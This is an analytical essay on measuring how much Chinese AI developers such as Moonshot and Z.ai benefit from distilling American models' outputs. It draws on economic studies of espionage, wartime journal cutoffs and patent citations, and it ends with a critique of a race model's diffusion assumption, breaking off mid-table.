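Fable 5's outputs could still have helped with K3's later training stages. The agencies' September advisory accused Moonshot of using "significant" Fable 5 data for K3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Fifteen days would be long enough to collect that data. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, collecting 4 billion tokens in that time takes about 27,000 exchanges a day, a small fraction of the rate that Anthropic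 attributes to Alibaba. Xian's reply also doesn't cover earlier Claude models, which Moonshot had more time to use. But "significant" describes the amount of data, and the accusation includes no measurement of how much the data helped K3.

Several observers argued from K3's quality that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese developers' progress. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert credited Moonshot with scaling up known methods, data and tools, and thought distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks models, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gave most of the credit to talent, infrastructure and resources, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain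 ground* (2026). A speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) took a similar view of Chinese developers in general, but called distillation an important problem. These are all judgments about how much distillation helped, and a very good model is only indirect evidence for them, because its developer could have had both excellent engineers and a lot of help from distillation.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, judged in *On Kimi K3* that the model was "somewhat distilled", probably better on benchmarks than in practical use, and about six months behind the best closed models overall. Its post-training seemed closer to the frontier than its pre-training. We would expect this if training on a leader's outputs had helped, since it helps post-training most, but also if the company were short of chips and good at reinforcement learning. Moonshot could distinguish between these explanations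 by repeating K3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the same base model, without the disputed data, and comparing the results.

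## How have economists separated copying from general progress?

When AI developers improve together, copying is hard to isolate because of the reflection problem, which Manski named in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Similarly, someone who saw a person and their mirror image move together, but didn't know how mirrors work, couldn't tell which was causing the other's movements.

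For a leader and a follower, we can write the problem as

follower's progress = c + b × leader's progress

where b is the fraction of the leader's progress that reaches the follower and c is progress from everything else, all in natural logarithms. Suppose both become six times as efficient in a year. If b is 0 and c is ln 6, the follower learned nothing from the leader. If b is 1 and c is 0, it learned everything. More years of data won't settle the matter if c changes from year to year, because a good year for the whole field would speed up both developers just as copying would.

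Manski found that researchers can't infer influence from such data unless they already know who might be influencing whom. Even then, the inference depends heavily on how the groups differ in other ways. If the developers that trained on Claude's outputs were exactly the ones short of chips, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the outputs from the effect of the shortage, however much data they had on those developers' results.

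One remedy is a control group of developers that had the same opportunities to improve but no access to the leak. If developers with access cut their costs ninefold in a year, and similar developers without access cut theirs 4.5-fold, leakage explains a factor of 2, and λ is 50%. This works only if both groups would have improved equally fast without the leak, which is doubtful if ambitious companies copy more. A natural experiment reduces that problem because an event unrelated to the companies' own plans, such as a war or a spy's retirement, changes who has access.

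### Spy reports by industry

East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept a database of the technical information that its agents sent home from the West. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to find out whether the industries that received more stolen information caught up faster. They matched 151,627 reports to 16 industries, using keywords such as "Chemistry" and "IBM". For each industry, they also estimated total factor productivity, which is how much output an industry gets from given amounts of labor and capital. They then fitted, in simplified form,

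change in the West–East gap = ρ × (reports ÷ output) + patents + initial gap + industry effect + period effect

The change in the gap covers three years, and the reports come from the three years before. The period effect removes anything that helped or hurt all of East Germany's industries at once, and the industry effect removes each industry's long-run trend. So ρ (rho) measures whether an industry did unusually well after receiving unusually many reports.

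An extra 1.4 spy reports per million euros of output (one standard deviation) narrowed East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany by about 7% over the next three years. But East Germany may have sent its spies to industries where it expected to fall behind, or to those where it expected to catch up, and either would bias the estimate. Glitz and Meyersson therefore also looked at what happened when agents who had reported steadily suddenly stopped, many of them probably because they had retired or changed jobs. The estimated effect more than doubled, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Glitz and Meyersson don't know why each agent stopped, and if West German counterintelligence concentrated on industries that were about to advance quickly, the larger estimate is too high.

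As another check, they tested whether the reports predicted progress in 18 other developed countries, which never received them. Measured by output per worker, the combined effect was −0.015, compared with −0.038 for East Germany, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This offers only limited support, because the 95% interval, about −0.058 to 0.028, includes the East German figure.

The total benefit is uncertain too. In the 2017 paper, the ratio of West German to East German productivity would have been about 6% higher in 1989 without espionage. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of a working-paper version, gives 9.5%. In the published article, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), the East-to-West ratio would have been 13.3% lower without espionage. This means spying raised it by about 15%, the figure in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets*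 (2020). The estimate more than doubled between versions, although the question and the archive were the same. Espionage helped in every version, but none suggests that it closed most of the gap. By the 2017 figures, West German industry was still almost three times as productive as East German industry in 1989.

The total is modest partly because East Germany did less research of its own, as measured by its patents, when it received more reports. In the 2017 simulation, extra East German research would have made up for roughly a quarter of the loss from having no spies. We should likewise expect an AI follower to spend more on experiments if there were no leakage, and so recover some of the loss. A counterfactual that holds its research fixed therefore overstates λ.

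The findings on quality suggest that counting exchanges may be a misleading way to measure distillation. East German evaluators graded many of the reports and gave only 2.8% of those the highest grade. These reports had by far the largest effect per report, while those graded "average" or "valuable" had no detectable effect. Reports graded as low in value also seemed to help, so the grades may not be very reliable. Industries already close to the West German level gained about 12 times as much per report as those furthest behind, presumably because their engineers could use the information.

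An AI researcher could copy this design by treating skills as industries. For each follower, the researcher would need to know how many of a leader's outputs it collected each month for coding, mathematics or computer use, and how its gap with the leader in each skill changed afterwards. A talented team or a large supply of chips should help with most skills, so a gain only in the skills that the follower had copied would be good evidence of leakage. The test scores exist, but public accusations mostly give a single total for each company's campaign, which the leaders could break down by skill using their own logs. Even with that breakdown, training on coding examples might also improve mathematics, which would make the effect of copying look smaller than it is.

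East Germany also had few lawful ways to learn from the West because of the trade embargo. Today's AI followers can read the leaders' papers and hire their former staff, so theft probably adds less to what they know than it did for East Germany.

### When the journals stopped arriving

A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard's library before the First World War, and about 500 days by 1917. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, calculated these delays from librarians' stamps on each issue. The war divided scientists between the Allies and the German-led Central Powers, and Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

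The share of citations going to new work from the enemy camp also fell by about 85%, relative to citations of research from home. It is more likely that scientists hadn't seen this work than that they refused to cite it for political reasons. Such a refusal should also have reduced citations to the enemy's prewar research, but those didn't fall disproportionately.

To measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists whose fields had relied on the best foreign research with scientists whose fields had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on work from the other camp, while American biologists had depended more on American work. The calculation is

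effect = (biochemists' output after 1914 − before) − (biologists' output after 1914 − before)

This comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that reduced the output of all American scientists equally, such as military service. The estimates imply that biochemists published about 30% less than they would have if their output had followed the same path as the biologists'.

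If we assume that the biochemists worked as hard as before, each paper took about 1.4 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.7), so access to foreign research had been giving them an imitation advantage, λ, of about 30%. This is only their additional benefit compared with biologists, who also lost some foreign research.

As with the spy reports, most of the benefit came from a small part of the knowledge. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, output also fell 5 to 15 times more among scientists of above-median productivity than among the rest. If AI followers are similar, a cut in access could affect one or two strong teams greatly and an average developer very little.

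The war could have affected scientists in ways other than interrupting their access to foreign research, so Iaria and colleagues allowed each field within each camp to vary over time in its own way. Their results held, including when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. From more than 6,500 obituaries, they also found that scientists who had relied on foreign research weren't more likely to die. But the war interrupted journals, conferences and personal contact together, so we can't use their estimate to value any one of these channels.

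Researchers could learn as much from an AI company's sudden withdrawal of its model only if they knew how much each follower had relied on it. Iaria and colleagues could infer earlier reliance from prewar citations, but AI developers don't publish how much they rely on another company's model. There are also far fewer AI developers than the 15,891 university scientists that the 1914 records list in the five fields studied. In a group that large, a few brilliant or unlucky people could hardly change the result, but one unusually good team could change the result of a study of AI developers.

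### Time or experience?

Costs fall as outside technology improves, but they also fall because producers get better with practice. A common way to describe both effects is

log(cost) = constant − b × log(total produced so far) − r × time

Here b is the effect of experience, and r is the rate at which costs would fall without it. The two are usually hard to separate because, when production grows at a steady rate, the logarithm of total production rises in a straight line over time.

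This problem is extreme in AI. If a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, the natural logarithm of its total compute eventually rises by about 1.6 a year. The log of cost then falls by 1.6b + r a year, and every combination of b and r that gives the same total fits the data equally well.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied United States military production during the Second World War because it rose quickly and then fell, instead of growing steadily. Suppose a factory makes 100 tanks in its first year, then 200, 400 and 800, and after that 400, 200 and 100. By the fourth year its total output has grown from 100 to 1,500, almost four doublings. Over the next three years the total reaches only 2,200, about half a doubling. If costs fall just as fast in those last three years, time must be the main cause, but if they almost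 stop falling, the main cause must be experience.

Products that get cheaper usually sell better, so falling costs can cause high production as well as result from it. The war helped with this problem too because, according to the summary published by INET Oxford, wartime demand for military products was largely independent of their cost. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), found that experience and outside technological progress contributed to falling costs in roughly similar proportions.

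The time trend in this design includes anything that improved with the calendar, such as better machine tools or a method one factory picked up from another. The design therefore separates a producer's own experience from everything else, but not leakage from shared progress. Wartime pressure may also have lowered costs in its own right. Plants that couldn't keep up with orders improved their methods, sent work to other firms and tried to reduce absenteeism, and they might have done less of this in peacetime.

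The distinction still matters for AI, because a newcomer benefits from the passage of time but not from the leader's experience, unless that experience leaks. Suppose half of the measured software progress, on a logarithmic scale, comes from what each developer learns in its own experiments. A newcomer without leakage or experience would get only the other half. For the $10 million follower, this raises λ from 10% to 63%, the same as if half of the trend depended on leakage. A follower that had run many experiments itself would have a λ between those two values. The one-half share comes from wartime factories and is only an illustration, because nobody knows the right share for AI.

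To estimate how much a developer's own experience contributes to its progress, researchers would need each developer's annual spending on experiments, which companies rarely disclose. They would also need a case in which a developer gained little experience while the rest of the field carried on, perhaps because it lost most of its chips for a year. If the developer returned with methods as good as everyone else's, its own experiments probably hadn't been very important. But it might also have spent the year learning from the leader, so researchers would still need a record of its exposure to the leader's work.

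### Controls that share the same trend

In 1993, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson asked whether inventors learn more from nearby inventors than from distant ones. Patents cite earlier patents, which provides a record of what inventors drew on that AI models lack. But a high share of local citations doesn't prove that knowledge spreads more easily over short distances. If most companies that make a certain product are in one city, their patents will often cite each other because most of the relevant patents come from there.

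Economists have used matching to separate copying from general progress. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* paired each patent that cited an earlier one with a control patent from around the same time and in a similar technology. It then compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same place as the cited patent. The citing patents did so more often at the country, state and metropolitan levels, which looked like good evidence that knowledge spreads locally.

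In 2005, Thompson and Fox-Kean objected that the original test defined "similar technology" too broadly. When they chose controls from narrower categories, much of the apparent local spillover disappeared (summarized in AcaWiki's *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*).

Suppose 10% of citing patents come from the same city as the patent they cite, compared with 4% of controls from the same broad class. Local learning seems to account for the difference of 6 percentage points. But if the city specializes in one narrow technology within that class, and 9% of controls from that technology also come from the city, then 5 of those points reflect where the industry is located and only 1 is left.

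But a narrower comparison can remove some of the learning that the researcher is trying to measure, because inventors working on almost the same problem may all have learned from the original patent, including those who didn't cite it. The original team, Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, responded the same year in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers* (2005), and the argument over patent citations continued.

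Arora, Belenzon and Lee (2017), in *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers*, tested the method with citations that were unlikely to reflect knowledge passing from the cited invention to the citing one. Their evidence challenged the idea that local learning explains why citations cluster. They concluded that local knowledge flows may well exist, but patent citations probably don't capture them.

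AI researchers could use the same test on claims that a follower's model resembles a leader's. They would compare the follower's model with one the leader trained later, which the follower couldn't have copied. If the resemblance is just as strong as with the leader's earlier model, it probably comes from shared methods and data. Researchers would need reliable training dates, not just release dates.

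Choosing a control group for a follower involves the same compromise as choosing one for a patent. If we compare a company that trained a reasoning model on OpenAI's outputs in late 2024 with the average developer of the time, the company will seem to have gained a lot from copying, because reasoning models were improving quickly for everyone working on them. A better control would be a developer with similar chips and a similar base model that was also working on reasoning. But that developer had just as much reason to copy OpenAI, and we seldom know whether it did. The small developers in Mertens and colleagues' baseline may have copied too.

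Failed thefts may provide better controls. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) collects 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms between 1995 and 2024. In some, the spy never delivered anything. For example, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets to take to a competitor in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him first. These firms also had secrets that someone wanted, so they should resemble the firms that lost theirs more closely than an average firm does.

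Revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years at firms that lost information, while firms where the theft failed had no such decline. The results for whole industries were less clear, because Chinese exports rose even in sectors where the spying had failed. A study of only the successful thefts would have credited them with growth that was happening anyway, and we make the same mistake when we attribute an AI follower's entire saving to leakage.

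Kao and Tadepalli measured what the victims lost, which may differ from what the thieves saved, and they had only the cases that became public. For distillation, the closest equivalent to a failed theft is a company that tried to collect a leader's outputs but lost its accounts before it had gathered much. Comparing its next model with those of companies that weren't caught in time would be one of the fairer tests available, but leaders would have to publish both failed and successful attempts.

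## What happens to followers when access to the leader is cut?

AI has had no cutoff as clean as the wartime interruption of scientific journals. The closest cases are when a leader described its method only in outline, and when American companies tried to block Chinese developers from using their models.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report a median error of 0.96 ångströms for a protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) DeepMind outlined the method in a half-hour talk but gave no date for releasing the details. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate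 prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list what a rival could learn from the conference:

- The network reads raw lists of related protein sequences, not statistics calculated from them.
- It uses attention, which lets distant parts of a protein influence each other directly.
- One track handles the sequence and another handles distances, and the two repeatedly exchange information.
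- A further network adjusts the positions of atoms in three dimensions.
- All of these parts learn together from errors in the final structure.

AlphaFold 2's exact architecture and training methods stayed secret, so Baek's team at the University of Washington had to try many ways of connecting the parts. The team's first two-track network beat its earlier method, and adding a parallel third track for positions in space worked better still. The team published the result, RoseTTAFold, about seven months after the talk, on the same day as DeepMind's full paper. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on the contest's proteins, about 10 points below AlphaFold 2.

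An outline and proof that the approach worked were evidently enough for this team to get close. But the team was unusually strong, as its earlier method had come second at CASP14, and we don't know how far it would have got in seven months without the talk. The remaining 10-point gap also isn't a good measure of how much DeepMind gained from secrecy. Baek and colleagues suspected that the gap was partly due to their chips' limited memory, which restricted the size of the networks they could try.

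It isn't clear that the follower saved any training compute. Epoch AI estimates 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for RoseTTAFold, which trained for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, and 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. The RoseTTAFold estimate matches chips running at 30% of their ordinary 16-bit speed. The V100 also has specialized matrix units that are four times as fast, and at 30% of their speed the total would be 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly twice AlphaFold 2's. The AlphaFold 2 estimate is about right for a single 11-day run on 128 of Google's TPU cores, but DeepMind trained five versions, plus an earlier model whose predictions became training data. The follower could therefore have used half as much compute as DeepMind on final runs, or more than DeepMind did. It probably saved more on research.

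*OpenProteinSet* describes the training of OpenFold, a later copy of AlphaFold 2 made after DeepMind had released both the method and the weights. OpenFold nearly matched the original, scoring 73.8 on 90 protein domains from the next contest, compared with AlphaFold 2's 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Its developers followed the published recipe and also used AlphaFold 2 to generate part of the training data, because training the whole system from scratch would have cost too much. We can't tell how much of the match came from the recipe and how much from the weights. The contests also used different proteins and scoring, so we can't subtract one gap from the other to measure the value of the missing details.

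### Restrictions on American models

Language models offer several dates on which access got harder.

| Date | Restriction | What outsiders saw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI starts blocking developers in China from connecting to its models | The gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch's index shrinks to about 3 points by January 2025 |
| September 2025 | Anthropic bars companies that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate | The gap is about 9 points in November, but open models are only four months behind on average in early 2026 |
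| During 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic strengthen their safeguards against distillation | Insiders report delays at Z.ai and Moonshot |
| November 19, 2026 | The United States restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centers | Too early to say |

Followers didn't visibly slow down after either of the first two restrictions. Chinese developers were catching up in late 2024, just after OpenAI's block, and on the Artificial Analysis index they have improved faster than American ones since about the time of Anthropic's new rules. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) still described a shrinking gap in July 2026. This would be good evidence that American outputs are worth little to followers if the restrictions had ended access and nothing else had changed.

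But Chinese developers kept getting the outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. OpenAI didn't announce o1 until September, two months after the block, so someone must have collected those answers while the block was in place. The largest campaigns that Anthropic has reported also took place after it tightened its rules. Because followers can evade these restrictions, we can learn little from them about what followers would lose without the outputs.

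The safeguards of 2026 may have had more effect, but that isn't yet clear from the scores. In a reply on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a forum page, StanislavKrym wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162 on Epoch's index, a level an American model had first passed exactly six months earlier. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the same index in July, so Moonshot may have lost about a month. The chip rule came later, so it can't explain that loss. But K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index when Moonshot published its weights, and that four-month difference between the indexes is far larger than the one-month change we're trying to detect.

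### The delays of November 2026

On November 26, Reuters reported that Z.ai was behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that Moonshot feared much longer gaps between its releases (carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish training by the end of the year, but the person said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

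Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. A person familiar with the company also said that the safeguards had slowed its work (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Moonshot has reportedly started training on outputs from Google's and Meta's latest models, now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's are harder to copy.

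One delay in these reports had already happened, and insiders expected several others. Washington announced the chip rule on November 16, three days before it took effect. The rule probably had little to do with Z.ai's missed date, because Z.ai would have needed to be nearly finished by then to release the model in November. The expected delays are mainly about computing power, and Moonshot's doubled interval depends entirely on losing it.

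We can convert a delay into an imitation advantage if we assume that a follower spends the same amount every month:

λ = delay ÷ (planned development time + delay)

If GLM-5.5 was supposed to take six months and took seven, and the loss of outputs caused the whole delay, λ would be 14%. If it caused half the delay, λ would be about 8%. These figures are only illustrations, because the planned time for GLM-5.5 isn't public. The same formula gives 50% for Moonshot's forecast, but that figure doesn't measure leakage, because the forecast is about losing chips.

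Z.ai had other reasons to be late. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on November 23. Training at a new scale often brings unexpected problems. Z.ai has also begun using its own data center, with Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's, and moving a training system to unfamiliar hardware takes time.

Reuters's sources were anonymous, so we can't judge how much they knew about the causes. A company that misses a deadline has a reason to blame restrictions, especially in front of investors, and a company that wants the restrictions lifted has a reason to describe them as harmful. But blaming a delay on safeguards against distillation amounts to admitting that the company relied on distillation, which it would normally prefer to hide. I therefore give some weight to the claim that the safeguards mattered,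 but very little to any claim about how much they mattered.

American officials have incentives too. One told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reports. The two sides disagree about how much losing access to the outputs would delay Chinese developers, but both could accept that it would cause some delay.

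From November 19 onward, any slowdown will have at least two possible causes. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) explains that supplying American chips to a foreign data center now requires a license if the center gives Chinese firms more computing power than about 750 H100s. At 30% utilization, that many chips would take more than five months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run, which was small by 2026 standards. Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly decisive for Kimi K3.

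Comparing the two companies might help a little, because they depend on foreign chips to different degrees. Moonshot rents computing abroad to train its models, while Z.ai has its own data center. If chips are the main problem, Moonshot should slow down more. But Z.ai also seems to need foreign computing for GLM-5.5, and with only two companies, one brilliant researcher or one failed training run could reverse the result.

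Researchers should also compare models on their release dates, because longer gaps between releases raise the average lag even if new models are no further behind at release. If every new Moonshot model is three months behind on its release date, the average lag is six months when Moonshot releases a model every six months and nine months when it releases one every year.

### A better test: heavy and light users

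Suppose that on a known date the leaders cut off several followers. Some had trained heavily on American outputs and others had hardly used them. To hold compute fixed, we should measure each follower's efficiency and not its raw score:

efficiency = compute a typical developer would need for the same score ÷ compute the follower used

The typical developer should be the same one throughout, for example one using the methods of early 2026. The effect of the cut is then

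effect = (heavy users' growth after ÷ before) ÷ (light users' growth after ÷ before)

where growth is the factor by which efficiency rises in a year. If it was 6 for heavy users in the year before the cut and 4 in the year after, while light users stayed at 5, the effect is 0.67. Heavy users would need 1.5 times as much compute as they would have needed with continued access, which is a λ of 33%.

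The expected effect is small, so this test needs good data. In our earlier examples of distillation, λ ranged from 16% to 40%. At the growth rates we used for the lag, losing that much would put a follower only 0.6 to 1.8 months further behind, compared with 2.4 months for losing half its chips. A study that ignored a moderate loss of chips could therefore overestimate the effect of losing the leader's outputs several times over.

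Researchers should write down what they expect before they see the results, because almost any slowdown can be made to fit one of these explanations afterwards.

| Explanation | Heavy users compared with light users | Which skills suffer | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the leaders' outputs saved a lot | Their efficiency grows more slowly | Mainly those they had copied, such as agentic coding | In models whose later training follows the cut |
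| Shared progress explained most of the saving | No difference | None in particular | No change at the cut |
| Followers lost chips | No difference once we allow for compute | Most skills, including knowledge of obscure facts | When the chips become unavailable |
| Followers lost AI help with their research | Slower only if they also used more AI assistance | Most skills | Soon after the cut, then gradually more |
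| The companies were late for ordinary reasons | No difference | No consistent pattern | Before the cut as often as after it |

The fourth explanation is that followers lose the help American models give their developers. tilmanr and Schaeffer list such help to Chinese developers separately from distillation, as they do the training environments that Chinese companies buy. An engineer who loses Claude as a coding assistant works more slowly even if the company never trained on Claude's output. To separate this effect from the loss of distillation, researchers would need to know how much each follower used American models for writing code and how much for making training data. The leaders' logs could provide a rough split.

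Researchers would also have to choose the companies carefully. A leader tends to cut off the followers it notices, which are often those that have just improved quickly. These companies might slow down anyway, since few developers have two exceptional years in a row, and the study would then exaggerate the effect of losing access. Researchers could reduce this bias by studying a rule that applies to every company in a country, and by classifying companies as heavy or light users of the leader's model based on their behavior well before the rule was announced. Followers that expect a cutoff may also collect extra outputs in the last weeks, which would make their progress look unusually good before the cutoff and less bad after it.

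Researchers could keep the chip rule out of the comparison by using only models that finished training before November 19, or only followers in countries the rule doesn't affect. Either choice would leave few models. They could check the method by pretending the cut happened on other dates. If these false cuts often produce effects as large as the real one, the result is weak evidence that losing access mattered.

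#### What would make the effect look too small

If heavy users still get half of the outputs they want through resellers or false accounts, cutting access measures only the value of the other half. Doubling the measured effect wouldn't correct for this, because a follower that has to choose will probably keep the most useful outputs. The leaders could estimate how many outputs still got through, but they can count only the accounts they have found.

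A similar problem arises when followers switch to another leader's model. If a follower cut off from Claude can copy from a Google model instead, the test would measure only how much more it gains from Claude than from the next best model. That figure is right for Anthropic if it wants to know what its own safeguards achieve, but too low for a government that wants to know what would happen if every leader cut off access. Some followers will also turn to open models, which may themselves have been trained on the outputs of American ones.

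This last route can also contaminate the comparison group. Suppose a light user never uses Claude directly but trains on Kimi's outputs. If the cut makes the next Kimi model worse, the light user is set back too, and the difference between the two groups shrinks. Researchers should therefore record which open models each developer used as teachers.

A follower that loses access can keep using the data it has already collected. The Shanghai researchers translated their o1 answers and turned them into 10,750 training examples, which they could reuse on any number of models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is part of distillation's appeal, because the answer to one expensive question can be used repeatedly. Alibaba researchers published a paper in April 2025 that used training material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both models came out before OpenAI's block, so their outputs could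 have been collected before it. Stored data should be least useful for skills that the leaders' models acquired after the cut, so those skills are the best place to look for an effect of losing access.

Followers can also respond by doing more research. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If the safeguards had encouraged work like this, they would have set Z.ai back less than its old reliance on American outputs suggests, just as East Germany would have recovered part of its loss from having no spies. The test measures the loss that remains after such responses. That loss is what matters for policy, but it is smaller than the immediate value of the outputs.

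### The laboratory version

An experiment can avoid most of these problems. Researchers would train one copy of a base model on data from a stronger teacher, and an identical copy only on its own attempts and human-written data. They would then compare the two models' scores at the same cost, though it is hard to decide what that cost should include.

| Budget includes | Question it answers |
|---|---|
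| The student's own training | How much does a follower save if the outputs are free? |
| Also the computing used to write the outputs | Does it still save if someone charges it for them at cost? |
| Also a share of the teacher's training | Does learning from a teacher reduce the total computation needed? |

The comparison depends heavily on how much of the teacher's training compute is counted toward the student. By the standard approximations, R1 needed about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distill it, and a 32-billion-parameter student needs about 8 × 10²⁰ to train on them once. R1's own training took about 4 × 10²⁴, almost 4,000 times as much as those two steps together. If all of that were counted toward one student, the copy trained without a teacher would get enough extra compute to train another R1.

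The most useful result would be a break-even number of students. If N students share the teacher, each pays 1/N of the cost of training it. Researchers could increase N until both copies score equally well. If the break-even number is three, teachers make training cheaper for the field as a whole. If it is 3,000, most of the follower's saving is computation that someone else paid for.

λ depends only on what the follower pays, so researchers should use the first or second budget. They would keep raising the compute for the copy trained without a teacher until it matched the copy trained with one. If it needed three times as much compute, λ would be 67% for that stage of training and lower for the whole project.

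Busbridge and colleagues have already compared distillation with ordinary training at equal total compute, using small models that learned from a teacher's word probabilities. The dispute over Chinese developers, however, is about large models that learn from written solutions and records of coding work, followed by reinforcement learning. The experiment should use this second kind of data, and it should give the model copy trained without a teacher the best available training. If that copy just repeats its fine-tuning while the other learns from excellent solutions, the experiment will overstate the teacher's value.

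Leftover access is a problem even in a laboratory. The base model, like DeepSeek-V3, may already have learned from OpenAI answers on web pages, which would give both copies some of the benefit from the start. Using only web text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would mostly solve this, but the base model would then be older than any a real follower would use. The researchers also have to keep the teacher out of less obvious jobs, such as grading answers, filtering documents or choosing the training settings. If they used the teacher to perfect a recipe and then trained both copies with it, the copy without a teacher would still have received some of the teacher's help.

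A third copy, trained on outputs from a good open model, would show how much a closed leader adds when a substitute exists. The experiment also needs an explicit rule for counting the cost of stored data. If researchers use the same 4 billion tokens to train ten students, they should count a tenth of the cost of generating those tokens toward each student. They should repeat the experiment with several base models and random starting points, since a single pair could differ by chance.

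OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their outputs to train competing models, so outside researchers would need permission, or would have to use an open model as the teacher and give the student only its text. The leaders could run the experiment themselves, and they have the most suitable teachers. But they also have a stake in the result, so they should publish the design before they start and let someone else score the models on private tests.

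## How can AI race models overstate leakage, and what follows from the error?

Nobody has published the experiments that would settle how much followers depend on leaders, so people who build race models have to assume a number. The assumption matters most when they model what would happen if the leader stopped, because a follower would slow down if it mostly copied but not if it had its own sources of progress.

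*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a leading country could pause AI development before its rival caught up, and when the two could sustain an agreement to pause together. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, sets out the equations and inputs clearly, so readers can trace where the numbers come from. In the paper's main scenario, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, but this figure is not a measurement.

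### Gan's follower equation

Gan's follower makes progress in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower's own research speeds up as it adds computing power and as its models get better at helping with research. The other term, which Gan calls algorithmic diffusion, is the transfer of knowledge developed at the frontier. It closes a share δ (delta) of the gap each month, 10.6% in the main scenario, and stops once the follower catches up. The equation has no separate term for shared progress, so if a university with no connection to the leader publishes a useful method, the benefit has to be counted as either own research or diffusion. A modeler who sets own research too low will attribute that benefit to the leader.

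Suppose the follower is six months behind and moving as fast as the leader, with 20% of its speed coming from its own research and 80% from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower continues at full speed at first. When it has closed half the gap, diffusion has halved, and the follower is moving at 60% of its original speed. With a sixth of the gap left, it is moving at a third of its original speed. It takes about 12 months to close a gap that the leader covered in six.

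To get the general formula, let r be the constant speed of the follower's own research and G the gap when the leader stops.

1. After the halt, the gap shrinks each month by r plus δ times whatever gap is left. After t months it is (G + r/δ)e^(−δt) − r/δ.
2. This reaches zero after ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months, where u = δG ÷ r is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the halt.
3. Before the halt, the follower kept pace by moving r + δG a month, so its lag was G ÷ (r + δG) months.
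4. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Diffusion's share of the follower's progress is s = u ÷ (1 + u). In terms of s, the same ratio is −ln(1 − s) ÷ s. It is 1 when there is no diffusion and rises without limit as s approaches 100%.

### Where the 81% comes from

Gan had no measurement of diffusion, so the paper infers it from the ratio of catch-up time to lag. Its inputs are a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months, which Gan takes from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both inputs are judgments in a worked example. With a six-month lag the ratio is 2, which makes u about 3.9 and the diffusion share 80%. Gan's full model, in which research accelerates as AI improves, gives 81%. Gan describes this share as "model-implied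 rather than directly measured".

The table shows the share for other judgments. Gan reports the last column, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Lag | Catch-up time of 8 months | 10 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
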